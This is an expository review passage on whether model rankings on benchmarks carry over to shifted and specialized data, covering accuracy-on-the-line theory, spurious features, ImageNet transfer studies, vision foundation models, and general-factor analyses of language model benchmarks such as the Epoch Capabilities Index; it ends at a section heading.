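Miller and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical setting in which the line appears. Suppose a picture is a list of d numbers, x, and belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. Within a class the numbers scatter around the mean yμ in a bell curve, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and answers with the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is then

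accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The probit transform undoes Φ and leaves the quantity in the brackets, which we can call m.

The shifted pictures have a new mean, μ′ = αμ + βΔ, and a new standard deviation, σ′ = γσ. Here α, β and γ are fixed numbers and Δ is a random direction of length one. Putting these into the formula gives the transformed accuracy on the shifted pictures:

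m′ = (α/γ) × m + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second is each classifier's deviation from that line, which depends on the angle between its weights and the random direction Δ. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this term is usually close to zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most (β/(γσ))√(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

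If α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, a classifier with 84% accuracy on the familiar pictures has m = 1, so m′ is about 0.7 and its accuracy on the shifted pictures is about 76%. With 100,000 dimensions, there is a 95% chance that the deviation stays within about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. With 100 dimensions, it could be four percentage points, which is enough to change the order of classifiers with similar accuracy.

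The argument holds only if Δ is unrelated to the classifiers. An attacker who picks the shift after studying the models breaks this condition, and pretraining data that contains information about the shift can break it too. The spread of the shifted data must also be the same multiple of the original spread in every direction, meaning that the two covariance matrices are proportional.

Otherwise, the ranking can reverse. For example, suppose classifier A relies on a feature with mean 1 and variance 1, which gives m = 1 and 84% accuracy, while classifier B relies on a feature with mean 0.15 and variance 0.01, which gives m = 1.5 and 93% accuracy. Adding random noise with variance 0.25 to both features lowers A's accuracy only to 81% but B's to 62%, because the noise is large compared with B's signal. The noise has the same variance for both features, even though their original variances differ.

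Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. The R² between models' accuracy on the original and noisy pictures was only 0.44 when the noise had equal strength in all directions, but 0.93 when it was shaped like the pictures' own variation. The theory assumes a setting far simpler than real photographs, and they don't claim that it explains every case, but here it predicted which kind of noise would disrupt the models' ranking.

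In 2020 Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra proposed a different explanation that doesn't rely on bell curves. They argued that models' accuracies on the old and new pictures fall along a line when the mix of pictures stays much the same and a weaker model seldom gets a picture right that a stronger one gets wrong. Under those conditions, a small change in the mix can't change the models' order much.

### Where the order breaks down or reverses

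Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar hospitals and on a new one in Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of breast cancer tissue. Models decide whether an image patch contains tumour. The new hospital supplied no training images and has its own staining and scanning methods. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

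Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the same images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* and found a pattern in the scatter. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, meaning familiar and shifted data.) They took ten copies of one network, pretrained from different random starts, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every copy, more passes meant slightly better results on familiar hospitals and worse ones at the new hospital. A second batch, trained with a method that pushes models to rely on different features, covered a wider range of accuracies and showed the trade-off clearly. They also found it to some extent on four of five other datasets.

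The cause is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which helps on familiar data and misleads elsewhere. If one kind of object usually appears against one background in training, a model can score well by checking the background. If the new pictures swap the backgrounds, the models that relied on them most will do worst. Teney and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that using one more spurious feature can lower the error on familiar data while raising it on shifted data.

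They argue that earlier studies missed this because of the models those studies chose. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks on one chart, the downward trends disappeared and left a vertical band, as a previous large study had reported. The criticism is fair, but their own set of models is also unusual, because it consists mostly of versions of the same network at different stages of training, while a buyer compares finished products. The result is more directly relevant to a developer deciding when to stop training. It affects buyers indirectly, because if every developer keeps the version with the best benchmark score, the leaderboard never lists a version that scored half a point lower on the benchmark but five points higher elsewhere.

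In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that a reversal can also occur when wrong labels are combined with shortcuts. They trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was a clue to the right label, and corrupted the labels with a probability of one half. Among models trained until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones, those that did better on familiar images tended to do worse on shifted ones. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when the models stopped short of memorising the noise.

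To fit a wrong label, a model has to use details of the picture that are irrelevant to the task. Each detail gets a small weight, which does little harm on familiar data, but a shift that alters many of these details at once can change the model's answer. In the simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data. A carefully labelled dataset is likely to have a noise rate far below one half, and in a second experiment with coloured handwritten digits the correlation stayed positive at low noise levels. The finding therefore raises more concern about data scraped from the web than about ImageNet.

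### Do benchmarks with a line test the right thing?

The tidy lines could mean that shortcuts seldom do much damage in practice, or that the usual benchmarks contain few shifts that would expose them. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the line, so they consider these datasets poor tests of robustness to shortcuts. They recommend looking for natural disruptions, such as a pandemic, that change the misleading cues.

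Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on photographs that usually show cows on grass and camels on sand. The model may learn to label any animal on grass a cow, and testing it on more photographs of cows on grass won't reveal the error.

The argument is sound as a criticism of tests that claim to measure robustness, but it doesn't show how often models' shortcuts will fail on a buyer's own data. Someone whose new photographs are much like the old ones has the mild shift that the linear trends describe, but a hospital with different scanners may face a larger one.

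*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study with the same lead author, suggests that both situations can exist inside a single test set. The study used a program that searches a shifted test set for the pictures on which better models do worse. Its chest X-ray models were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth, which had 71,433 images. The task was to detect any abnormality in an X-ray. Across all the images, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. Within a subset of 55,000 images, or 77%, it was −0.60. The models' accuracies differed so much on the remaining 23% that those images determined the overall ranking. The table shows, for four of the datasets, the largest subset the search found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

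| Dataset | Models | Shifted images | Largest subset with an inverse correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Camelyon17, one of two new hospitals | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 |

A program that searches for images producing a negative correlation will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had a weak one, so hard or mislabelled pictures alone don't explain the negative correlation. In the wildlife set, the chosen images tended to show animals half hidden or photographed in infrared, while the rest looked more like the training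 pictures.

Still, a real user's pictures are not chosen by such a search. The ranking would mislead a hospital only if its patients resembled the chosen subset more than the full set, which is hard to judge from outside. A group of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, appeared in 68% of the chosen X-rays and 61% of the full set, a gap too small for most hospitals to notice.

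Some methods estimate a model's accuracy on new pictures without labels, which would let a buyer check a model cheaply. According to *ODP-Bench* (2025), these methods fail on datasets with strong shortcuts, where a buyer most needs the check.

### The disagreement over ImageNet-A

Drawings and deliberately difficult photographs differ more from ImageNet than a new set of ordinary pictures does. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, tested 12 models on five variants of the benchmark. The models all use the ResNet-50 network design and are self-supervised, meaning that they learned from pictures without labels before a final layer learned the classes. ReaL is the original test with better labels, and v2 is the set that Recht and colleagues built. Rendition contains artistic and other stylised versions of the objects, Sketch contains drawings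 without colour or texture, and Adversarial, usually called ImageNet-A, contains natural photographs that most networks get wrong.

The table gives the ordinary correlation with ImageNet accuracy that Ozbulak and colleagues report, and Spearman's ρ worked out from the ranks they list.

| Variant | Range of accuracy | Correlation r | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 74.0–81.4% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
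| v2 | 52.8–61.4% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Rendition | 15.1–24.4% | about 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Sketch | 15.2–26.1% | about 0.6 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial (ImageNet-A) | 1.1–3.3% | about 0.6 | 0.77 |

Two models, DINO and SwAV, cause most of the disagreement on drawings and sketches. They rank first and second on ImageNet, but DINO is seventh and SwAV eighth on Rendition, and SwAV is seventh and DINO eighth on Sketch. Among the other ten models, ρ is 0.89 on Rendition and 0.93 on Sketch. However, someone choosing by ImageNet rank would have picked one of the two that drop. DINO beats the third-placed model, MoCo, by 0.7 points on ImageNet but trails it by 6.9 points on Sketch.

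In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a very different result for ImageNet-A. Across 63 models, accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNet-A had a Spearman correlation of 97.9%. They concluded that the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A now measure little beyond general performance.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of statistic, since ρ for the 12 self-supervised models is 0.77 rather than 0.6. Most of the rest probably comes from the different sets of models. Ren and colleagues' list runs from small networks built for phones, such as MobileNet, to very large recent ones, such as DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2-huge, and many of its models were also trained on a much larger version of ImageNet or other big datasets. Larger size and extra data can improve both scores. The 12 self-supervised models, by contrast, share one design, and their ImageNet scores span less than nine points.

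Noise and the choice of pictures also weaken the evidence from the smaller panel. Its models classify only about 80 to 250 of the 7,500 ImageNet-A pictures correctly, and eight of the 12 score between 1.1% and 1.6%, so a few dozen pictures decide their order. The pictures are also ones that a ResNet-50 tends to get wrong, and every model in the panel is a ResNet-50, so the test is unlikely to separate them well. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar possibility, that ImageNet-A may have measured a distinct property in earlier models.

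Neither study isolates these causes. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' 63 models are ResNet-50s trained with different methods. A separate correlation for those eleven would show how much the wide range of designs contributes to the overall correlation.

The 97.9% also applies only to fixed sets of photographs. Ren and colleagues tested a separate panel of models against an attack called PGD, which makes small changes to each picture to fool the model, and the correlation between accuracy under attack and ordinary accuracy was −41.8%. Miller and colleagues' theory excludes this case because the attacker chooses the shift with knowledge of the model. The choice of models also contributed to the result, since most had been trained to resist such attacks to different degrees, and that training often lowers ordinary accuracy.

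The age of the models also matters. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that researchers designed the ImageNet-era tests around styles of picture missing from the training data, whereas models now learn from huge web collections that include many of those styles. Sketches were new to a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, but they may be familiar to a model trained on the web. If so, a high correlation on Sketch today is weaker evidence that models keep their ranking on pictures that are new to them.

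## Image models on different and specialized visual tasks

The tests in the previous section kept the same classes and changed only the pictures. A botanist who wants to identify pressed plants has new classes too, and usually a few thousand labelled pictures. The common approach to such a job is transfer learning, which means downloading a network pretrained on ImageNet and adapting it. ImageNet rank helps in choosing a network only if the networks that do better on ImageNet also do better after adaptation.

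### Reusing networks on web photographs

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested whether models that do better on ImageNet also do better on other image datasets. They used 16 convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition, with ImageNet accuracy from 71.6% to 80.8%. The 12 other datasets covered everyday objects, food, birds, pets, flowers, cars, aircraft, textures and scenes, and each had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images.

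A network turns a picture into a list of a thousand or more numbers, called features, and its last layer turns the features into a label. Kornblith and colleagues reused each network in two ways. With frozen features, they trained only a new last layer for the new classes. With fine-tuning, they started from the ImageNet weights and trained the whole network on the new pictures. For comparison, they also trained each design from random weights. The table shows how ImageNet accuracy correlated with average accuracy over the 12 datasets.

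| Use of the network | Correlation r | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Training from scratch | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Frozen features, networks as publicly released | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The agreement in the top two rows is striking because the networks span only nine points on ImageNet. But averaging over 12 datasets cancels out much of what is peculiar to each, so agreement is likely to be somewhat lower on a single dataset.

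The last row is closest to the situation of someone who downloads a model, because Kornblith and colleagues retrained all 16 networks with identical settings for the other rows. Developers had trained the public versions with various settings, and four common choices made the features worse for other tasks. One was label smoothing, which teaches a network to be a little less certain of each label. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but they affected transfer with frozen features by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Fine-tuning removed most of the problem.

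Pretraining on ImageNet helped little on two datasets, one of car models and one of aircraft. Inception v4, the best network on both, reached 92.7% accuracy on cars when trained from scratch and 93.3% when fine-tuned, and 88.8% and 89.0% on aircraft. ImageNet contains more car pictures than the car dataset does, but it sorts them into ten broad types, while the car dataset has 196 combinations of make, model and year. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy still did better on both datasets, so the ranking of designs was useful even though the pretrained weights added little.

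### Pictures taken for a practical purpose

*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) reached a much less encouraging result than Kornblith's study five years earlier. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt point out that all 12 datasets in the earlier study came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. They chose six datasets collected to solve practical problems and fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each.

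Over the full range, networks that scored higher on ImageNet mostly scored higher on these tasks too. Little of that trend remained among networks above 70% on ImageNet, the range anyone would choose from. The last column converts the slopes that Fang and colleagues fitted into the gain that came with ten extra points on ImageNet, with every score on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Correlation above 70% | Gain per ten ImageNet points |
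|---|---|---|
| Melanoma in photographs of skin | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The narrow range of networks tested can't be the main reason the results differ from the earlier study's, because that study's 16 networks covered an even narrower range. Fang and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 part of that study with their own methods and found the same strong correlation. They conclude that the tasks themselves differ, and that ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on other web pictures much better than on pictures from elsewhere.

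Visual similarity to ImageNet is a poor guide to whether models with higher ImageNet accuracy will do better on a task. Accuracy on cassava leaves, which are ordinary colour photographs, barely rises with ImageNet accuracy, while the steepest rise is on microscope images that look nothing like those in ImageNet. Fang and colleagues suggest that larger networks help most on tasks with a lot of room for improvement.

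On the satellite task, every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%, so a flat trend was inevitable and the choice of network hardly mattered. The eye task is more worrying, because better results were possible but networks that did better on ImageNet didn't achieve them. Models grade the damage from 0 to 4, and the score measures agreement with clinicians, where 1 is perfect. Varying the colours and geometry of the training pictures added about 0.03 to the score. With larger images and extra data as well, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and ResNet-152, which does better on ImageNet, scored 0.890. The winner of the public competition on the same data reached 0.936 by combining several models and using 88,702 additional images. In the cassava competition, the winner's three networks scored between 88.8% and 89.5% on their own and 91.3% together.

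The relationship was even weaker for chest X-rays. In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) trained 16 convolutional networks on CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. They scored each network by AUC, the chance that it rates an X-ray with a given finding higher than one without it, averaged over six labels. The Spearman correlation between AUC and ImageNet accuracy was 0.08 for networks trained from scratch and 0.06 for networks that started from ImageNet weights.

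The figure for networks trained from scratch deserves more weight than the figure for pretrained networks. The pretrained networks all scored between 0.853 and 0.866, and each score is uncertain by about 0.013 either way. EfficientNet-B2 came first and the larger EfficientNet-B3 came last, which looks a lot like chance. Any ranking of these networks would be unreliable, and choosing the wrong one would barely lower the score. The networks trained from scratch scored from 0.814 to 0.866, a range far larger than the uncertainty, so there were real differences that ImageNet accuracy didn't track. DenseNet, ResNet and Inception usually beat EfficientNet and MobileNet, newer designs that researchers had found partly by automated search for high ImageNet accuracy. Ke and colleagues suspect that the search fitted ImageNet too closely. With 16 networks, though, a true correlation of up to about 0.5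 would still be compatible with the result.

### Training afresh and reusing a trained model

An ImageNet score depends on a network's design and on how its developers trained it. Training the same designs from scratch on new data tests whether a design that learns well from ImageNet learns well from other data too. Reusing a trained network also tests whether what it learned from ImageNet is useful elsewhere, so a design could do well on one test and poorly on the other.

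*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tests whether model designs rank the same way on ImageNet and on a very different dataset. Salaudeen and Hardt gave the new dataset ImageNet's dimensions, 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, and made it as different as they could in other respects. They excluded every ImageNet class and drew the pictures from LAION-5B, a huge crawl of captioned web images. A language model matched captions to class definitions, and nobody checked the labels. A classifier could tell which of the two datasets a picture came from 97% of the time.

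They then trained nine well-known designs on it, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). They fixed the number of tuning runs per design in advance because they already knew the ImageNet order and might have unintentionally tuned towards it. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but all nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. Each design's improvement over AlexNet was also nearly the same on both, with a correlation of 0.99.

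The nine milestone models span a decade of progress, so most are easy to rank, but a few perform so similarly that the perfect match between rankings is partly luck. The result is still strong evidence that ImageNet's particular classes and careful labels did not determine which designs did best. It does not contradict Fang and colleagues, because the images came from the web.

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) also trained models from scratch in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* and got a very different answer. They drew 500 convolutional designs at random, all needing about the same amount of computation, and trained each one on ImageNet and eight other datasets. They also made smaller versions of ImageNet with 100, 10, 5 and 2 classes. For each dataset, the table gives Spearman's ρ between the designs' errors on that dataset and their errors on the full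 ImageNet, then on the ImageNet version with the closest number of classes.

| Dataset | Classes | ρ, full ImageNet | ρ, closest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum beetles | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Landscapes and buildings | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
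| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.51 |

When ImageNet was cut to two classes, models' errors on it were almost unrelated to their errors on the full version, though the pictures came from the same source. The number of classes mattered more than the amount of data, judging by a control with all 1,000 classes but only ten pictures of each. Depth seems to be part of the reason. The best designs for ImageNet had at least ten blocks of layers, while the best for power lines had fewer than ten. The deeper networks also did worse on the power-line training pictures, so memorising those pictures doesn't explain their worse results.

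The two studies are compatible because they tested different conditions. Salaudeen and Hardt kept ImageNet's scale and compared famous designs that differ a great deal in accuracy. Tuggener and colleagues changed the scale and compared random designs that need equal computation, many of them poor. Kornblith and colleagues' results for networks trained from scratch are consistent with both, with a correlation of 0.86 on datasets of more than 10,000 pictures and 0.29 on smaller ones. The ImageNet order of designs is probably a reliable guide for training a new network on a million labelled pictures, but not on 8,000 pictures in two classes.

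Pretraining on ImageNet makes networks' rankings on other datasets more similar to their ImageNet rankings, at least where pretraining helps. When Tuggener and colleagues started from ImageNet weights instead, the correlation with ImageNet rose most on the datasets where pretraining cut errors most, because the reused networks keep some of their ImageNet ability. The source of the weights also matters. Salaudeen and Hardt found that networks pretrained on ImageNet gave notably better frozen features for CIFAR-10 than the same designs pretrained on ImageNot. A dataset can therefore be nearly as good as ImageNet for ranking designs but clearly worse for producing weights to reuse. The same distinction applies when developers fine-tune a language model before testing it.

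### Vision foundation models in 2025 and 2026

Many current vision models learn from hundreds of millions of images or more, either with captions or with no labels. Their ImageNet score then usually comes from a simple classifier trained on their frozen features, so it is already a transfer result. Such broad training might make ImageNet rankings hold across more tasks.

ImageNet accuracy has not predicted model rankings well on wildlife pictures. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 models with frozen features on nine ecological tasks, such as naming fungi, recognising individual beluga whales and classifying the behaviour of animals filmed by drone. Spearman's ρ between ImageNet accuracy and the average over the nine tasks was 0.55 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.64). Among models above 75% on ImageNet it was 0.42 (0.15 to 0.65), so a drop at the top is likely but not certain. Another passage in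 the paper gives a fall from 0.82 to 0.55, without intervals. Stevens estimates that ImageNet puts about 22% of pairs in the wrong order overall and 30% at the top. His formula is exact for Kendall's τ rather than Spearman's ρ, and the arccos formula used earlier gives about 31% and 36%.

The table shows the best model from each family that passed 75%. The scores give rare species the same weight as common ones.

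| Model | ImageNet | Average of nine tasks | Fungi | Pressed plants | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 88.9 | 43.5 | 39.0 | 65.2 | 29.3 |
| SigLIP | 87.8 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 63.7 | 25.7 |
| DINOv2 | 86.7 | 41.7 | 34.2 | 64.3 | 30.5 |
| AIMv2 | 86.7 | 36.9 | 34.4 | 48.3 | 20.5 |
| CLIP | 83.9 | 36.7 | 27.7 | 53.6 | 23.2 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 80.0 | 41.7 | 51.0 | 73.1 | 24.7 |

The ImageNet leader also has the best average, so it would have been a good choice for a user with a mixture of ecological tasks. It would have been a poor choice for a mycologist, because BioCLIP 2, which was trained on pictures of living things, beats SigLIP 2 by 12 points on fungi despite ranking last of the six on ImageNet. Across the best models of all 11 families, whose ImageNet scores run from 33.9% to 88.9%, ρ is 0.92, which again shows how much a wide range of models makes a leaderboard look more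 predictive. Stevens tested only frozen features, so fine-tuning might change these results.

Models trained for medicine have had less of an advantage. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that DINOv3, which Meta trained on natural images, beat the medical models BiomedCLIP and CT-Net on several tasks. DINOv3 did poorly on microscope slides of tissue, electron microscopy and PET scans. Larger versions were not reliably better than smaller ones. *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification* (2025) likewise reports that three medically trained models were generally weaker than the general-purpose ones it tested, though the figures for the medical models came from another team.

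General models also rank differently from field to field. *Advancements in Medical Image Classification through Fine-Tuning Natural Domain Foundation Models* (2025) tested models on four datasets, covering chest X-rays, skin lesions, mammograms and retinas. AIMv2 came first on all four, and DINOv2 and SAM 2 also did very well. In Stevens's tests, AIMv2 was well behind DINOv2. SAM 2 was last of the 11 families on both ImageNet and the ecological average, so a shortlist for medical work based on ImageNet would have excluded it.

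For satellite images, the sensor can matter more than the model's general quality, because many satellites record infrared and other bands that ordinary photographs lack. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025) found that, after fine-tuning, models built for Earth observation consistently beat ResNet-50 but not larger networks trained on natural images, particularly on high-resolution images in ordinary colour. The order reverses for crop classification, where Prithvi-EO-2.0, an Earth-observation model, outperforms a DINOv3 model ten times its size that uses only red, green and blue.

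Published rankings of models on satellite images need some caution. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 152 papers and found 47 cases in which papers reported scores at least five points apart for what they described as the same model on the same benchmark. In 18 of these, the gap was ten points or more. Differences in the software around the model can produce such gaps, as they do for language models. *geo-eval-harness* (2026) instead runs 100 models through the same set-up. It leaves out two datasets on which most models scored above 95%.

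There is less evidence about vision models used as parts of larger systems. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compared vision networks inside models that answer questions about pictures. Larger versions of one design, MaxViT, classified pictures much better than the smallest version but gave weaker results in the combined system, especially at locating objects. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) tested four vision models inside robot controllers, and the best one for the smaller controller had the lowest ImageNet accuracy. Correlations between ImageNet accuracy and controller performance ranged from −0.40 to 0.20. With only four models, chance alone gives correlations a standard deviation of 0.58, so these results are not evidence for or against using ImageNet.

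### When the ImageNet order was a usable guide

The ImageNet ranking worked best for choosing between networks that were far apart in accuracy, and for tasks made of web photographs. Between networks that all scored above 70% or 75%, it worked well on web photographs if the networks had the same training settings or if the user fine-tuned them. It was also a good guide to which design to train from scratch, provided the new dataset was large and had many classes. Outside those conditions, the leading networks often performed similarly on the new task, so a wrong choice made little difference, but the fungus result shows that it could matter a lot when a specialist model was available.

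Some other measurements predicted rankings better than the usual ImageNet score. For self-supervised models, *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) found that accuracy after fine-tuning on only 1% or 10% of ImageNet's labels best predicted accuracy after fine-tuning on 11 other datasets. For each of six practical datasets, Fang and colleagues compared how well ImageNet scores and average scores on the other five predicted model rankings. The average had the higher rank correlation on four of the six (camera traps, eye damage, proteins and cassava), and those correlations were statistically significant. These four tasks have little in common except that their images weren't collected by searching the web, so a network's results on a few practical datasets can be informative even when the datasets come from unrelated fields.

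## Why scores on many language benchmarks rise together

In Fang and colleagues' practical image datasets, results on unrelated tasks helped to predict one another, and language benchmarks show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Models that do well on science questions also tend to do well on coding and mathematics, and Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. How useful a leaderboard is for someone with an unusual task depends largely on why these scores rise together.

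In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, and he proposed a single quantity behind them, which he called g. The equivalent for AI is the general factor, a single underlying quantity, estimated from many benchmarks, that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores. A model's capability score is its estimated position on this factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the statistical fact that scores move together from the theory that one ability causes it, which people often confuse. Godfrey Thomson argued as early as 1916 that overlap among many small abilities could produce the same pattern.

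### From a table of scores to one factor

Researchers start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They standardize each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a standardized score z of 1 is one standard deviation above average. Without this step, a benchmark with scores from 5% to 95% would outweigh one with scores from 80% to 90%.

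The usual next step is principal component analysis. It looks for the weighted sum of a model's K standardized scores

G = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_K z_K

that varies most from model to model, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. If all the weights are positive and similar in size, it acts as a general factor, because a model can score high on it only by doing well nearly everywhere. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of what the first leaves over.

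Each standardized column has variance 1, so the total variance is K. The variance of G divided by K is the share of the differences between models that the first component accounts for. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, and r isn't negative, the share is

share = r + (1 − r)/K

Krakauer applied the method to 19 models' scores on five well-known benchmarks, and the first component explained 90% of the variance. After he subtracted each benchmark's upward trend over time, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71 and the first component explained 77% of the variance, as the formula predicts. Using few benchmarks inflates this share. Even with four uncorrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain a quarter of the variance under the formula.

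Even random numbers produce components, so researchers generate random tables of the same size and keep only the components larger than those from the random tables. This check is called parallel analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used it and found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one factor that explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three factors passed the check.

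### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a full table, and most public tables are mostly gaps, since nobody runs every model on every benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this with a method from educational testing, where students who sat different exams need marks on a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

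score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores climb as capability rises past D. σ is the logistic curve, which flattens near 0% and 100%.

For example, in data that Epoch AI published in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability score of 130 and got 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort had a capability score of 150 and got 87%. Applying ln(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of the logistic curve, converts those percentages to −2.59 and 1.90. These values differ by 4.49 over 20 points of capability, so the slope α is about 0.22 and the difficulty D is about 141.5. A model with a capability score of 140 should get about 42%.

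The same data include 12 model settings within one point of 140, which scored between 53% and 78%, so the curve through two models fits poorly. With D = 138 and α = 0.3, the curve predicts 8% at 130, 65% at 140 and 97% at 150. This is much closer for the middle group but ten points too high for GPT-5. A computer makes this kind of compromise for every benchmark at once, adjusting all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to minimize the squared errors.

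Ho and colleagues estimated values for 179 models and 38 benchmarks from 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Adding the same number to every model's capability (C) and every benchmark's difficulty (D) changes no prediction, so the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The index includes only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI says the current index draws on 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

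A single capability score per model fits the benchmark data fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. When Ho and colleagues used capability scores to predict METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, the scores accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The wide range of models METR tested raises these figures. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't really capture what models can do and say they chose it for simplicity.

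### The component that separates Claude

Among the 12 settings with capability scores near 140, the five Claude models average 62% on the mathematics problems and the other seven average 73%. This gap of 11 percentage points suggests that a single score misses some differences between models. In this group, knowing a model's developer helps a lot in predicting whether it does better or worse on these problems.

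Epoch AI found the same pattern using principal component analysis. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks. The second, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", had only borderline support in the parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights were on tests where agents do office work, operate a computer or build a factory in the game Factorio. Its largest negative weights were on tests of understanding video and images and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The five models highest on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

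Ho and colleagues found a similar split in their prediction errors. On SWE-bench Verified, their formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Someone choosing a model for coding or for work with photographs would therefore miss useful information by relying only on the capability score.

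These are models from 2024 and 2025, and later Claude models may have a different profile.

### Predicting most scores from a few

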